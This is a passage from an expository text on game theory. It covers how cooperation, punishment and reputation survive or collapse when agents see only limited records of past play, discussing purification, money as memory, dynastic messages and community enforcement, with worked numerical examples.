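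Now suppose that the store and the competitor choose at the same time. If the competitor stayed out and the store prepared to fight in the previous period, they do the same again. Otherwise, the competitor enters and the store gives way. Once the store has given way, it can't keep later competitors out by fighting an entrant, because the next competitor would see that the previous one entered, and would enter too. If the store is patient enough, this is an equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers to follow the rule.

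The collapse depends on the order of moves rather than the length of players' lives. Bhaskar and colleagues extend the argument to all games in which only one player moves at a time and social memory is finite. If each player strictly prefers its prescribed move after every history, no player's behaviour can depend on past events that don't affect current or future payoffs. Game theorists call such strategies Markov strategies, and agents who use them never punish anyone merely for a past defection. The same logic applies to long-lived players who take turns and choose to use only a fixed window of recent history, even if they remember everything.

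Some cooperation is still possible in a prisoner's dilemma where players take turns changing their moves. Each move stays in force until that player's next turn, so it affects current payoffs, and even a Markov strategy can respond to it. But after a breakdown, the players must randomise to return to cooperation.

Cooperation can also fail when players act at the same time. In the organisation with one junior and one senior, the senior always defects and only the junior has a choice to make, so cooperation collapses if newcomers see only a fixed number of past periods. In a larger organisation with longer careers, several members would still have periods left to play, and they might be able to make each other carry out a punishment. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise finds that cooperation fails for certain classes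 of games when new entrants see only recent play.

### What people do

Experiments suggest that people give more than the theorem predicts, but rarely because they fear punishment. Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1998) examined whether it matters that players can monitor each other's gifts in *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment*. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995) reports an experiment that varied whether later generations could observe what earlier ones had given and reward or punish them for it. Subjects made fairly large voluntary transfers, even after they had experience with the game. The amount did not seem to depend much on whether others could monitor it, and there were only weak signs that subjects rewarded generosity towards an earlier generation.

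If the subjects had cared only about their own payoffs, they should have given nothing when nobody could see their gifts. Their generosity therefore counts against the theorem as a prediction of how people behave, but not against its proof, which assumes an endless line of self-interested agents. The study's explanation is that the game's public-good features outweighed the opportunities for reward and punishment. In the gift game, for example, a person who cares about the group may give because a cost of 1 creates a benefit of 3.

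In other experiments, people could use history but made little use of it. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), subjects played a simple overlapping-generations game and also wrote down strategies for it. Cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium in this game, but the subjects failed to use the links between periods that make it possible.

Xu and Potters (2018), in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, studied two-person organisations, some of which replaced one member at a time and some both at once. When members overlap, a newcomer can reward or punish a colleague for how that colleague treated someone who has since left. Newcomers responded to the organisation's history, as the cooperative equilibrium requires, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially. The experiment varied whether members overlapped, not how far back they could see.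 It therefore tests whether people use the threats that history makes possible, but not what happens when they lose that history.

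## Three ways to rescue the gifts: randomising, money and messages

Giving breaks down under finite memory because the last agent who can see a refusal has no reason to react to it. But an agent who is indifferent between giving and refusing can still react to it, since either choice is optimal. Agents can create this indifference by randomising.

### Forgiving two refusals in three

Suppose each agent sees only its predecessor's act. It always gives after a gift, and gives with probability 2/3 after a refusal. An agent who gives loses 1 and later receives a gift worth 3, for a payoff of 2. An agent who refuses loses nothing and receives a gift with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of 3 × 2/3 = 2. Each agent is therefore willing to follow the rule, whatever its predecessor did. If the first agent gives, so does everyone else. If somebody refuses by mistake, giving resumes after 1.5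 refusals on average.

Other probabilities also work, as long as giving raises an agent's chance of receiving a gift by exactly 1/3. For example, agents could give half the time after a gift and one-sixth of the time after a refusal, but their average payoff would then be only 0.5. Pei shows that the same method supports gifts of the most efficient size whenever agents would rather give and receive that amount than give and receive nothing.

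This is the same trick that let players with noisy private signals cooperate in a belief-free equilibrium, and it has the same weakness. An agent forgives at the right rate only because doing so keeps its predecessor indifferent. Pei says this logic "sounds weird".

### Randomness without coin tosses

In 1973 John Harsanyi offered an explanation of mixed strategies in which nobody has to randomise. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, such as mood. The player acts on these small differences, so its behaviour looks random to everyone else.

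Pei illustrates this with two players who want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet, the player who prefers that place gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, both get 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to its own favourite place with probability 2/3. In a slight variation on Pei's example, each player also gets a private bonus for going to its favourite place, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.1. Each then goes there if its bonus exceeds about 0.03, which happens about 68% of the time. As the bonuses become smaller, this share approaches 2/3. Each player almost always has a strict preference, but neither can predict what the other will do.

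An equilibrium is purifiable if it approximates an equilibrium of a game in which each agent's payoffs include small random shocks that only that agent observes. Harsanyi proved that in almost all one-shot games with finitely many actions, every equilibrium is purifiable.

The gift equilibrium doesn't, as Bhaskar found in 1994. Suppose each agent gets a private bonus z from giving, which lies between −0.05 and 0.05 and is independent of everyone else's. Agent 11 sees only what agent 10 did, and agent 12 will see only what agent 11 does. If agent 12 gives with probability a after a gift and b after a refusal, agent 11 gives when

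z − 1 + 3a > 3b.

Agent 10's act doesn't appear in this condition, so agent 11 gives with the same probability whether agent 10 gave or refused. If agent 12 follows the original rule, for example, the condition becomes z > 0, and agent 11 gives half the time in either case. Agent 10 therefore gains nothing by giving, and would give only for a bonus above 1. Since every agent is in the same position as agent 10, nobody gives.

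Private shocks work in the meeting game because each player needs only one probability. In the gift game, an agent needs to give more often after a gift than after a refusal, although its payoffs are the same in both cases. Shocks can make the agent's choice look random, but they can't make it depend on an earlier act that doesn't affect its payoffs. This is true however small the shocks are.

### The general theorem

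Bhaskar and colleagues extended this result to a large class of games. In words:

> Suppose that (1) only one player moves at a time, (2) every player, except possibly one, lives for at most K periods and sees only what happens during its life, and (3) what players see of an act depends on that act and the current state of the game, but not on earlier acts. Then every purifiable equilibrium is Markov.

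Players in a Markov equilibrium never punish, though they may respond to things that affect payoffs, such as the capacity a rival has built. We can see why the theorem holds by considering a past event that no longer affects anyone's options or payoffs, and adding small private shocks to the game.

1. Ties almost never occur. Two actions are equally good only if the difference between their shocks exactly cancels the difference between their other payoffs, which has probability zero. Each player therefore almost always has a single best action.
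2. Players ignore their private past. A player may remember its own earlier shocks and hidden moves, but these affect neither its future shocks nor what others will do. Its best action is the same without them.
3. The event eventually becomes irrelevant to everybody. Once all the short-lived players who saw it have gone, their successors can't react to it. The long-lived player may still remember it, but has the same future either way and so makes the same choice.
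4. From here the argument runs backwards, as in the proof for pure strategies. The last short-lived player who could react to the event has no reason to, so neither does anyone before it.

The shocks replace the earlier proof's assumption that no two outcomes give a player the same payoff. By this argument, unlimited memory makes such a difference because a player will react to an old event only if some later player will react to it too, so the chain of reactions must continue forever.

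The version of the result for players with strict preferences needs no shocks, but it excludes all mixed strategies, including some reasonable ones. In a model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, two firms take turns setting prices and can keep them high with Markov strategies only if they randomise after certain price cuts. Bhaskar and colleagues want to keep equilibria like this one, and they show that for almost all payoffs in games with finitely many states and actions, Markov equilibria that don't depend on the date survive small shocks. Purifiability therefore excludes randomising that depends on irrelevant history, but usually allows other kinds.

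### The chain store

Bhaskar and colleagues illustrate the theorem with their chain-store game, in the version where the competitor moves first and pure strategies can't deter entry. The store gets 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it gives way to an entrant, and −c if it fights one. An entrant gains 1 if the store gives way and loses 1 if it fights.

Randomising makes deterrence possible. The store fights each entrant with probability one half, regardless of what happened before, so competitors are indifferent between entering and staying out. They enter with a low probability p if the last competitor stayed out or was fought, and with a higher probability q if the store let the last competitor in without a fight.

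The gap between q and p must make the store indifferent as well. Fighting costs the store c now and lowers the chance of entry in the next period by q − p. Each entry it avoids is worth 1 + c, because the store gets 1 instead of −c and the following competitor reacts to an empty market exactly as it would to a fight. The store is therefore indifferent if

c = δ(q − p)(1 + c), or q − p = c/[δ(1 + c)].

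With c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the gap is 0.625. If p is 0, no competitor ever enters, because the store would fight half the time, and if it gave way, the next competitor would enter with probability 0.625.

Suppose the competitor also gets a small private bonus if it stays out, and the store gets one if it fights. The next competitor will see only what happens in this period, so the store has no reason to consider the previous period when it meets an entrant, and it fights with the same probability whatever happened then. A competitor therefore expects the same payoff from entering whether or not the store gave way last time, and its bonus determines whether it enters. The probability of entry is the same in both cases, but the equilibrium requires the two probabilities to differ by 0.625. Fighting then costs the store c and deters nobody, so the store always gives way and every competitor enters.

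Bhaskar and colleagues note that this equilibrium is purifiable if competitors have unlimited memory, even though they would react almost entirely to the last period. So randomising fails here only when memory is limited.

### Players who move at the same time

The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, players who use win-stay, lose-shift strictly prefer to follow it when δ is above 1/2, so small shocks don't change their behaviour. The same holds for the strict equilibria that Mailath and Olszewski built with votes and a calendar.

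Shocks may still eliminate equilibria that depend on indifference. Suppose players in the running prisoner's dilemma see each other's moves perfectly, always cooperate after the other cooperated, and sometimes forgive a defection. At δ = 0.9, they must forgive about 63% of defections to keep each other indifferent. With a small private shock, each player still weighs the same cost of 1 against the same future reward, whatever the other did last. Each therefore cooperates equally often after cooperation and defection, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

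Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study the broader class of such strategies introduced by Ely and Välimäki, in which players also consider their own last move. They find that none of these equilibria is the limit of equilibria with one round of memory in the game with shocks. An earlier version of the paper states this result for almost all distributions of the shocks. However, players with infinite memory can approximate these equilibria. A strategy that appears to need one round of memory may thus need unlimited memory once payoffs vary slightly. In 2013 Bhaskar and colleagues described it as an open question whether some longer but finite memory would be enough.

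They also cite Marcin Pęski, who found conditions under which players can do no better than play a sequence of one-round equilibria. In his model, players receive very detailed signals and use strategies that sort all histories into finitely many groups.

### Is purifiability a fair demand?

Bhaskar and colleagues call purifiability "an uncontroversial requirement". They argue that every model leaves out some private variation in payoffs, so an equilibrium that disappears as soon as we allow for such variation is not a good prediction. Their test is also lenient, because an equilibrium passes if it survives for a single, conveniently chosen sequence of shock distributions, whereas Harsanyi's original approach required it to survive for all of them.

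But the agents in the test respond to even tiny differences in payoffs, and real agents may not. If everyone else follows the two-thirds rule in the gift game, an agent who ignores its bonus and follows the rule too loses at most 0.05. People who learned the rule as a custom might not break it to avoid such a small loss. The custom would still be fragile, because nobody has a reason to get the probability right. If agents came to forgive 70% of refusals instead of 67%, refusing would be worth 2.1 and giving only 2. It therefore seems reasonable to demand that equilibria of this kind survive tiny shocks, even if such shocks are not what would actually destroy them.

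The requirement that shocks be independent over time is more restrictive. Bhaskar and colleagues say that allowing dependence would violate the spirit of their analysis, but many private differences persist, such as how honest a seller is. Past acts then become relevant because they reveal something about future ones.

Pei describes a model of reputation by Liu and Skrzypacz. A long-lived seller faces a series of buyers who see only its last K acts, and there is a small chance that the seller is honest by nature. Buyers trust the seller more the longer ago it last cheated. A dishonest seller cheats whenever its visible record is clean and then gradually rebuilds trust. If K is large enough, a patient seller can secure almost the payoff it would get if it could commit to honesty. This model can't rescue the gift game directly, because each agent there makes only one choice and so can't benefit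 later from a reputation.

The theorem also requires that later players see earlier moves. Bhaskar and colleagues think this assumption is natural for decisions such as entering a market or building a factory, which take effect over a long time. They find it less convincing for everyday competition, where firms may set prices without knowing what their rivals have just chosen.

### A coin instead of a memory

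Bhaskar suggested in 1994 that money may help agents overcome the limits of social memory. In the gift game, for example, suppose the first old agent has a coin that nobody can eat, copy or split. Each young agent gives its predecessor a gift if it receives the coin in exchange, and otherwise refuses. When the young agent grows old, it can offer the coin to its own successor.

| The predecessor | The rule | Payoff from giving | Payoff from refusing |
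|---|---|---|---|
| Has the coin | Give and take the coin | 2 | 0 |
| Has no coin | Refuse | −1 | 0 |

Agents only need to see whether their predecessor has the coin and don't have to remember anything. They strictly prefer to follow the rule whether or not the predecessor has it, so small payoff shocks don't matter.

If an agent refuses the coin, its predecessor dies still holding it and giving ends for good, so the coin works like grim trigger. The rule relies on the rejected owner not leaving the coin to the agent who refused it, even though the owner then has nothing to gain by keeping it.

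The coin works where a short record fails because an agent can't create a coin by behaving well. Suppose agent 10 has refused. If agents see only the previous act, agent 11 can make a gift, and agent 12 will see what it would have seen if agent 10 had given. With the coin, agent 11 gets nothing in exchange for its gift, because agent 10 has no coin to offer. Agent 12 will then refuse agent 11, whatever agent 11 did. Agent 10's refusal therefore changes what agent 11 can achieve, which gives agent 11 a reason to react to it. If agents could forge coins, this would no longer be true, and an agent could refuse, pay with a forgery and get 3.

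Who owns the coin is part of the current state of the game, so agents who react to it are using a Markov strategy, which the theorem allows. But this doesn't fully explain why money works, because putting something into the state isn't enough, as Bhaskar and colleagues show with two versions of the chain store.

In one version, the current state includes the previous period's outcome. The mixed equilibrium is then formally Markov, but it still doesn't survive shocks unrelated to that outcome. In the other version, the state includes a permanent mark showing whether the store has ever given way to an entrant. Competitors stay out unless the mark shows that it has, and the store fights entrants to keep the mark clean. Everyone strictly prefers to follow these strategies, so the equilibrium survives small shocks.

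Neither the mark nor the previous outcome directly affects payoffs, but the mark can carry information from arbitrarily far back, while the previous outcome is out of date after one period. A coin resembles the mark because an agent can own it only if the chain of gifts has never broken.

Money doesn't guarantee gifts, however. If every agent expects its successor to refuse the coin, no agent has a reason to accept it, and nobody gives.

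### Money as a record of gifts

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, argues that money's only technological role is to keep records. In his example, John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. Although the money is useless in itself, it lets George know that John has already given something to someone else.

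In his general argument, Kocherlakota takes any economy that uses money and replaces the money with a complete history of transactions that everyone can see. People can then make gifts and keep an imaginary balance for each person, which rises when that person gives and falls when they receive. A higher balance entitles a person to larger gifts in future. Any outcome people could achieve with money is still achievable as an equilibrium of this gift economy, without any additional way to enforce contracts.

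*Money is Memory* (1996), Kocherlakota's more technical paper on the subject, defines money as an object in fixed supply that people neither value for itself nor use in production. It defines memory as an agent's knowledge of the full history of everyone it has dealt with, directly or indirectly. The paper proves that memory can replace money in a large class of economies, but that money can replace memory only in some of them.

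The gift game needs this second kind of replacement. According to Kocherlakota, money is a perfect memory device in the overlapping-generations model but a severely limited one in models where traders search for partners. Even in the gift game, a full history lets agents punish the culprit alone, whereas losing the only coin also punishes everyone who comes later.

A complete record also has drawbacks. Kocherlakota gives the example of a health insurer who sees all of a customer's medical purchases, infers a genetic risk of heart disease and refuses to insure that customer. The amount of money a person holds usually reveals too little to infer such a risk. His equivalence between money and memory therefore needs qualifying when people have lasting private characteristics.

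### Why elders can't simply tell

Agents might instead tell their successors what happened. In the gift game, agent 11 needs to know whether agent 10 refused out of selfishness or to punish agent 9. But agent 9 is dead, so the only living witness is agent 10, who wants a gift and will say that agent 9 deserved punishment whether or not this is true. If agents believed such claims, everyone could refuse to give and blame their predecessor.

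Bhaskar and colleagues leave communication out of their model, but they remark that silence is always an equilibrium. If nobody else reacts to old events, an agent can't gain by passing on news of them, because its successor does best to ignore the news. This follows from their theorem that even if one player has a perfect memory, that player won't use it to punish. However, the theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria in which agents talk and listen.

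Their other remark is about owners who sell their firms when they retire. Suppose a chain store is worth 100 to a buyer if it has always fought entrants and 60 if it hasn't. Every seller will then claim that the store has always fought, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that such sales can't pass on information about the distant past in a way that affects behaviour, but they don't prove it.

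### Honest testimony within a family

Agents have less reason to lie to successors whose interests they share. *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies games between dynasties, such as families or firms with a series of managers. Each member plays one round and knows about the past only from its predecessor's private message. Each member cares about its own payoff and those of all later members of its dynasty, and the discount factor δ measures how much weight it puts on the next member.

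They prove that honest messages can reproduce every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game, at any discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two dynasties can use grim trigger if δ is at least 1/3. Each member tells its successor whether anyone has ever defected. A lie would lead the successor to cooperate with a defector or defect against a cooperator, which would hurt the liar's own dynasty.

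This requires successors to believe some implausible messages. A member who hears about 1,000 past deviations could suspect that its predecessor made a mistake in the message, but in the equilibrium it believes the message and assumes that the other dynasties' members heard the same thing. Anderlini and colleagues justify this belief by assuming that errors in messages are far less likely than errors in play. The standard rules for beliefs in such games allow this assumption, but they also allow others.

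### When false memories persist

If players hold other beliefs, private messages can also make outcomes much worse. Anderlini and colleagues show that in many games with at least three dynasties, including the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently altruistic dynasties can end up with almost any feasible payoffs. Some of these are below the minmax payoff, which a single long-lived player could always secure.

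A dynasty can secure that payoff only if successive members cooperate, since each member controls just one round. When δ is close to 1, that round is a tiny part of the member's total payoff. In these equilibria, a member may discover that its dynasty is being punished and want its successor to respond differently, but no message would change the successor's response. Anderlini and colleagues prove that outcomes beyond those of the ordinary repeated game always involve this kind of breakdown in communication, in which members of the same generation have mismatched beliefs about one another.

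Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2009), in *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict*, apply the idea to two countries called France and Germany. In their numerical example, each country gets 2 in a cooperative peace and −10 in an all-out war. A country can always secure at least −8 by not fighting. If war takes up 90% of rounds and cooperative peace the rest, each country averages −8.8, which countries with perfect memories would not accept. Yet wars can be at least this frequent in equilibrium if leaders care enough about later generations.

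During the long wars, each leader fights because, if he refused, the other country would dominate the next peace and his own would get −1 a round instead of 2. Suppose a French leader refuses anyway and tells his successor. The successor didn't expect such a message and takes it for a mistake, so he continues the war, believing that a normal peace will follow. German leaders remember the refusal and dominate France when peace comes. A French leader who then realises what has happened can't convince the next one, so later leaders repeat the error.

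Physical evidence doesn't necessarily correct these beliefs. In the model, everyone can see a public record that matches each past round with a fixed probability, say 91%. The bad equilibrium exists at any accuracy below 100%. Leaders can ignore the record because their predecessors saw the actual events before sending messages, so a message could in principle contain better information than the record.

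Leaders with less information may avoid this trap. If they can't observe the other country's current action directly and see only the same imperfect evidence as everyone else, their private messages add no information. Anderlini and colleagues show that in any pure-strategy equilibrium, leaders must then rely on the evidence, and wars can't be arbitrarily frequent.

Public messages avoid the problem that each dynasty hears its own version of events. *Organizations and overlapping generations games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2004) studies organisations whose members learn about the past only from their predecessors. If communication is costly, a folk theorem holds only if members care at least somewhat about their successors, since otherwise they have no reason to communicate. When everyone can hear a manager's message, the folk theorem holds with payoffs that stay constant over time if communication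 costs are low enough or altruism is strong enough.

These equilibria need an unusual form of punishment, which sometimes happens long after both the culprit and the victim have left. Lagunoff and Matsui find that without such punishment, altruism can prevent cooperation that would otherwise be possible.

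## Punishing strangers on a short record

When agents keep changing partners, a cheat's later partners have to punish it, and they know only what its record shows. Small communities can manage without records if everyone who suffers a defection starts to defect too, because the defection then spreads until it reaches the culprit. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) repeats Glenn Ellison's objection to using this threat in a large population, which is that if even one agent always defects, the others will suspect that defection has already begun to spread and will defect too.

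### What a punishment does to the punisher's record

Records of an agent's own actions don't show whether a defection was justified, which limits the games in which strangers will punish each other. Let L be what an agent loses in future by adding a defection to its record. L is the same whether the agent cheated an honest partner or punished a known cheat. An agent will therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors only if

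gain from defecting against a cooperator ≤ L ≤ gain from defecting against a defector.

Papers on this subject usually rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector then gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −l, so defecting gains an agent g against a cooperator and l against a defector. Agents can strictly prefer both parts of the rule only if g < l.

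For the running payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, subtracting 1 and halving gives 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. Both g and l are 0.5, so the running game lies on the boundary. An agent that prefers to cooperate with honest partners also prefers to cooperate with cheats, so it won't punish them. If a lone cooperator got −1 instead of 0, l would be 1, and agents could strictly prefer to cooperate with honest partners and punish cheats.

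### Strangers who are indifferent

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, avoids this condition by making players indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. Each player sees its current partner's past actions and ignores its own. As Celiktemur (2011) summarises the results in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, strict equilibria sustain cooperation only if g < l, while equilibria based on indifference can do so for any positive g and l.

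In the running game, agents need to see only a partner's last action. At δ = 0.9, they always cooperate with a partner who cooperated last time and forgive about 63% of defections. The agents are strangers to their partners, but they need the same rate of forgiveness as two long-lived players who see each other's moves perfectly.

Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result fails if checking a partner's past has even an infinitesimal cost. An agent that gets the same payoff whatever it does can't gain from the information, so it won't bear that cost. Awaya restores the folk theorem by letting players talk to each other.

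In an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021, *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*) found that free information about partners' past play may not improve cooperation by itself. Their estimates suggest that some subjects always defected.

### Requiring a positive reason to punish

Clark and colleagues therefore consider only strict equilibria. In their model, players live for a random length of time, records sometimes contain errors, and nobody knows the date. They also assume that two partners never play one equilibrium of their current encounter if both would prefer another. With long lives and rare errors, records of a player's own actions can then support almost universal cooperation if

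g < l, and either g < 1 or l > g + g².

Otherwise everyone always defects. The running game fails the first condition, since g equals l.

The second condition matters when the temptation to defect is strong. At any time, each player in these equilibria belongs to one of three groups. Defectors always defect, "supercooperators" always cooperate, even with defectors, and "preciprocators" do whatever they expect their partner to do. Let S be the share of supercooperators and P the share of preciprocators.

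- A player who defects for life gets 1 + g from each supercooperator and 0 from everyone else. This must be worth less than full cooperation, so S(1 + g) < 1.
- Preciprocators must be willing to cooperate with each other. Clark and colleagues show that this requires P + S(l − g) > g.

Without supercooperators, the second inequality becomes P > g, which is impossible if g is 1 or more. Supercooperators can help, but S must stay below 1/(1 + g). Even if S reached that limit and everyone else were a preciprocator, P would be g/(1 + g) and the left side of the second inequality would be l/(1 + g), which exceeds g only if l > g + g².

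A preciprocator who meets a defector has to defect, which damages its record. A supercooperator cooperates instead, so defectors can exploit it, but its record doesn't get worse. Clark and colleagues let players become supercooperators just before they would have too many defections on their record and turn into permanent defectors. Fewer players then become permanent defectors, so preciprocators meet fewer defectors and damage their own records less often.

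### A few agents who ignore incentives

Heller and Mohlin use a different test of stability. Before each encounter, an agent sees k actions drawn at random from its partner's entire past. Nearly all agents are patient and maximise their payoffs, but a small fraction are committed to fixed behaviour. A perfect equilibrium in this model is the limit of equilibria as that fraction shrinks to zero.

Committed agents make records informative, because an agent who often defected in the past is more likely to defect now. If g > l, an agent gains more by defecting against a partner who is likely to cooperate, so agents are no more likely to defect against partners with bad records than against partners with good ones. A bad record therefore does no harm, and an agent who always defects does better than one who sometimes cooperates. Under a mild condition on the committed agents, universal defection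 is then the only perfect equilibrium, however many of a partner's past actions agents see.

If g < l and agents see at least two actions, full cooperation is possible, and essentially only one pattern supports it. Agents cooperate if the sample contains no defections and defect if it contains two or more. If it contains exactly one, they defect some of the time.

Heller and Mohlin give an example with g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, in which the committed agents defect at random half the time. Among partners whose sample contains one defection, two-thirds are ordinary agents who were punishing someone else, and one-third are committed agents. The chance that such a partner defects now is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the expected gain from defecting against it is 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3. The new defection will appear in two later samples on average. If a share q of agents punish a single defection,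 the expected loss is 2 × q × 4 = 8q, since each punishment lowers the payoff from 1 to −3. Agents are indifferent between defecting and cooperating if q = 1/6.

If everyone punished single defections, each defection would cause two more on average, and cooperation would collapse. If nobody did, an agent could defect occasionally and almost never be punished, because two of its defections would rarely appear in the same sample. With k = 1, agents can't reserve guaranteed punishment for repeated defections, and cooperation also requires g < 1.

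The running game is again a special case because g = l. Defecting then gains the same against everyone, so knowing that a partner is probably committed to defecting doesn't change an agent's choice. Cooperation is still a perfect equilibrium, and Takahashi's indifferent strategies can also support it. But Heller and Mohlin show that only universal defection here passes their further test of evolutionary stability, which requires any small group of agents who deviate together to do worse than the rest.

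### Recording what the partner faced

A record can also show what an agent's past partners did to it. Some online markets differ roughly in this way. Clark and colleagues note that eBay users rate a trader without knowing how the trader's earlier partners behaved, while Airbnb users can also look up the feedback a person left for others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a record of both sides' actions lets agents distinguish punishments from betrayals with a simple rule. Everyone starts in good standing. Agents in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against anyone in bad standing, and agents in bad standing always defect. A punishment therefore appears in the record as mutual defection, which doesn't hurt the punisher's standing, while a betrayal appears as a one-sided defection, which puts the defector in bad standing. Agents don't need to be told the standing of a partner's past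 partners, because they can infer it from those partners' actions.

In the version Clark and colleagues use in their proof, the victim of a one-sided defection also loses its good standing. Bad standing is permanent, so recording errors would gradually leave everyone in bad standing. To prevent this, they divide time into N interleaved threads. With N = 10, for example, partners in round 23 consider only what happened in rounds 13 and 3. An error in one thread then doesn't affect an agent's standing in the other nine.

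Heller and Mohlin find that showing both sides' actions is less effective at sustaining cooperation when agents see only a sample and some agents are committed. Cooperation is then a perfect equilibrium if g < (1 + l)/2, meaning that a lone defector gains less than half of what its partner loses, but not if g is larger.

The same condition applies if records show only that a round went wrong, without saying who defected. The reason is easiest to see in this case. To be unprofitable, each defection must provoke at least g/(1 + l) defections in return. But it marks the records of both the culprit and the victim, so it provokes twice as many. If 2g/(1 + l) is more than 1, defection spreads through the population. In the running game this number is 2/3, so defection dies out.

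When records show who defected, a strong temptation to defect causes a different problem. Agents must punish so often that most lone defectors in the records were punishing someone. A partner whose record shows a mutual defection is therefore more likely to be a committed defector than one who defected alone, so agents defect against partners with mutual defections. Because punishing a defector produces a mutual defection, it damages an agent's record more than cheating a cooperator does.

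Heller and Mohlin solve this by omitting from an agent's record what it did whenever its partner defected. A punishment then never counts against the punisher, and cooperation is possible for any g and l.

| What a new partner sees | Cooperation is possible if | Payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Own past actions, with indifferent players (Takahashi) | g and l are positive | Yes |
| Own past actions, with strict preferences (Clark and colleagues) | g < l, and g < 1 or l > g + g² | No |
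| Sample of own actions, with committed agents (Heller and Mohlin) | g < l | Borderline |
| Sample of both sides' actions, with committed agents (Heller and Mohlin) | g < (1 + l)/2 | Yes |
| Sample of actions towards cooperators only, with committed agents (Heller and Mohlin) | g and l are positive | Yes |
| Full record of both sides' actions, with strict preferences (Clark and colleagues) | g and l are positive | Yes |

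Heller and Mohlin draw their samples from an agent's whole past, but they show that the conditions for full cooperation also hold if agents discount the future and see only a partner's k most recent actions.

### Refusing to deal

An agent's record may not need to include its partners' actions if agents can punish in a way that nobody would mistake for cheating. Clark and colleagues add an option to walk away, which gives both partners the same payoff, better than being exploited but no better than mutual defection. In the running game, that payoff could be 1 each. Walking away from a cooperator would lower an agent's payoff from 3 to 1, so nobody is tempted to do it without cause, and the record doesn't have to count it as an offence. Agents can then walk away from known cheats without damaging their own standing.

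Lenders can punish borrowers by refusing a loan. V Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas study such a market in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (2019). Only one side can cheat in their model, so defection can't spread from one pair to the next. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that strangers in Bhaskar and Thomas's model can cooperate as efficiently as fixed partners. However, this depends on what lenders see, and a more exact record can make the outcome worse.

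Suppose a repaid loan is worth 2 to each side, compared with no loan. If the borrower defaults, it gets 3 and the lender loses 1. Lenders see exactly when a borrower defaulted in the last four periods, and they are supposed to refuse anyone with a default on record.

A default from exactly four periods ago will disappear from a borrower's record after this period. If a lender breaks the rule and lends to a borrower that has only this default on its record, the borrower faces the same choice as one with a clean record, because its record next period will be clean if it repays and show a new default if it doesn't. Borrowers with clean records repay, so this one will too, and the lender gains 2 by lending.

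Lenders therefore ignore defaults that are four periods old. The exclusion unravels one period at a time, like the threats in the gift game, until none is left. Borrowers then have no reason to repay, so nobody lends. Lenders could preserve some exclusion by randomising, but not in a purifiable equilibrium.

### Why a vaguer record can work better

Now suppose lenders see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last four periods, but not when. Accidental defaults are rare but ensure that there are always some borrowers with a default on record, spread evenly over the four periods. An unexpected loan would tempt most of them to default again. This would gain a borrower 1 at once, but it would restart the four periods of exclusion. At δ = 0.5, the borrower's choice depends on how much of its exclusion is left:

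| Time since default | Remaining exclusion after this period | Cost of defaulting again | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 3 periods | 0.125 | Default |
| 2 periods | 2 periods | 0.375 | Default |
| 3 periods | 1 period | 0.875 | Default |
| 4 periods | None | 1.875 | Repay |

A lender who can't tell these borrowers apart expects three out of four to default, so the average payoff from lending is (2 − 3)/4 = −0.25. The lender strictly prefers to refuse the loan, so the exclusion is credible. The borrower who is about to regain a clean record would still repay, but the lender can no longer identify that borrower.

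Patience can undermine this. At δ = 0.7, only the borrower who defaulted in the last period would default again, and lending to the whole group earns 1.25 on average. Lenders would have to keep defaults on record for at least 16 periods to make refusing worthwhile again. Bhaskar and Thomas find that granting loans to some borrowers with a default on record is another remedy. Those who default again start a new period of exclusion, so more of the group has defaulted recently, which makes the group riskier to lend to.

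### A cycle of trust and betrayal

Lenders in this example know that all borrowers have the same motives. By contrast, buyers in the reputation model of *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) don't know whether a long-lived seller is honest by nature or an opportunist. Each buyer sees the seller's last K acts and decides how far to trust the seller, for example by choosing the size of an order. Buyers don't see how earlier buyers behaved or know how long the seller has been in business.

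In Pei's model, when the seller is patient enough and gains more from cheating a buyer who trusts it more, buyers in equilibrium react only to the time since the last visible betrayal. If two records both contain a betrayal and differ only in the oldest visible act, buyers know in both cases that the seller is an opportunist. They would trust it more after one record only if they expected it to act more honestly there. But extra trust makes cheating more tempting, and the oldest act is about to disappear from the record, so it can't affect what the seller later loses by cheating. The opportunist would therefore act less honestly where buyers trusted it more, which contradicts their reason for trusting it. The same argument then applies to the next oldest act, and so on until only the time since the last betrayal matters.

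Let βⱼ be the probability that an opportunist acts honestly when j periods have passed since the last betrayal, and yⱼ the buyers' trust. Let μ be the probability that a seller with a clean record is honest by nature, and y* the buyers' trust in such a seller. Every stationary equilibrium then has the same pattern:

> 0 < β₀ < β₁ < ... < βₖ₋₁ < μ and y₀ < y₁ < ... < yₖ₋₁ < y*, where k = K. An opportunist with a clean record is certain to betray.

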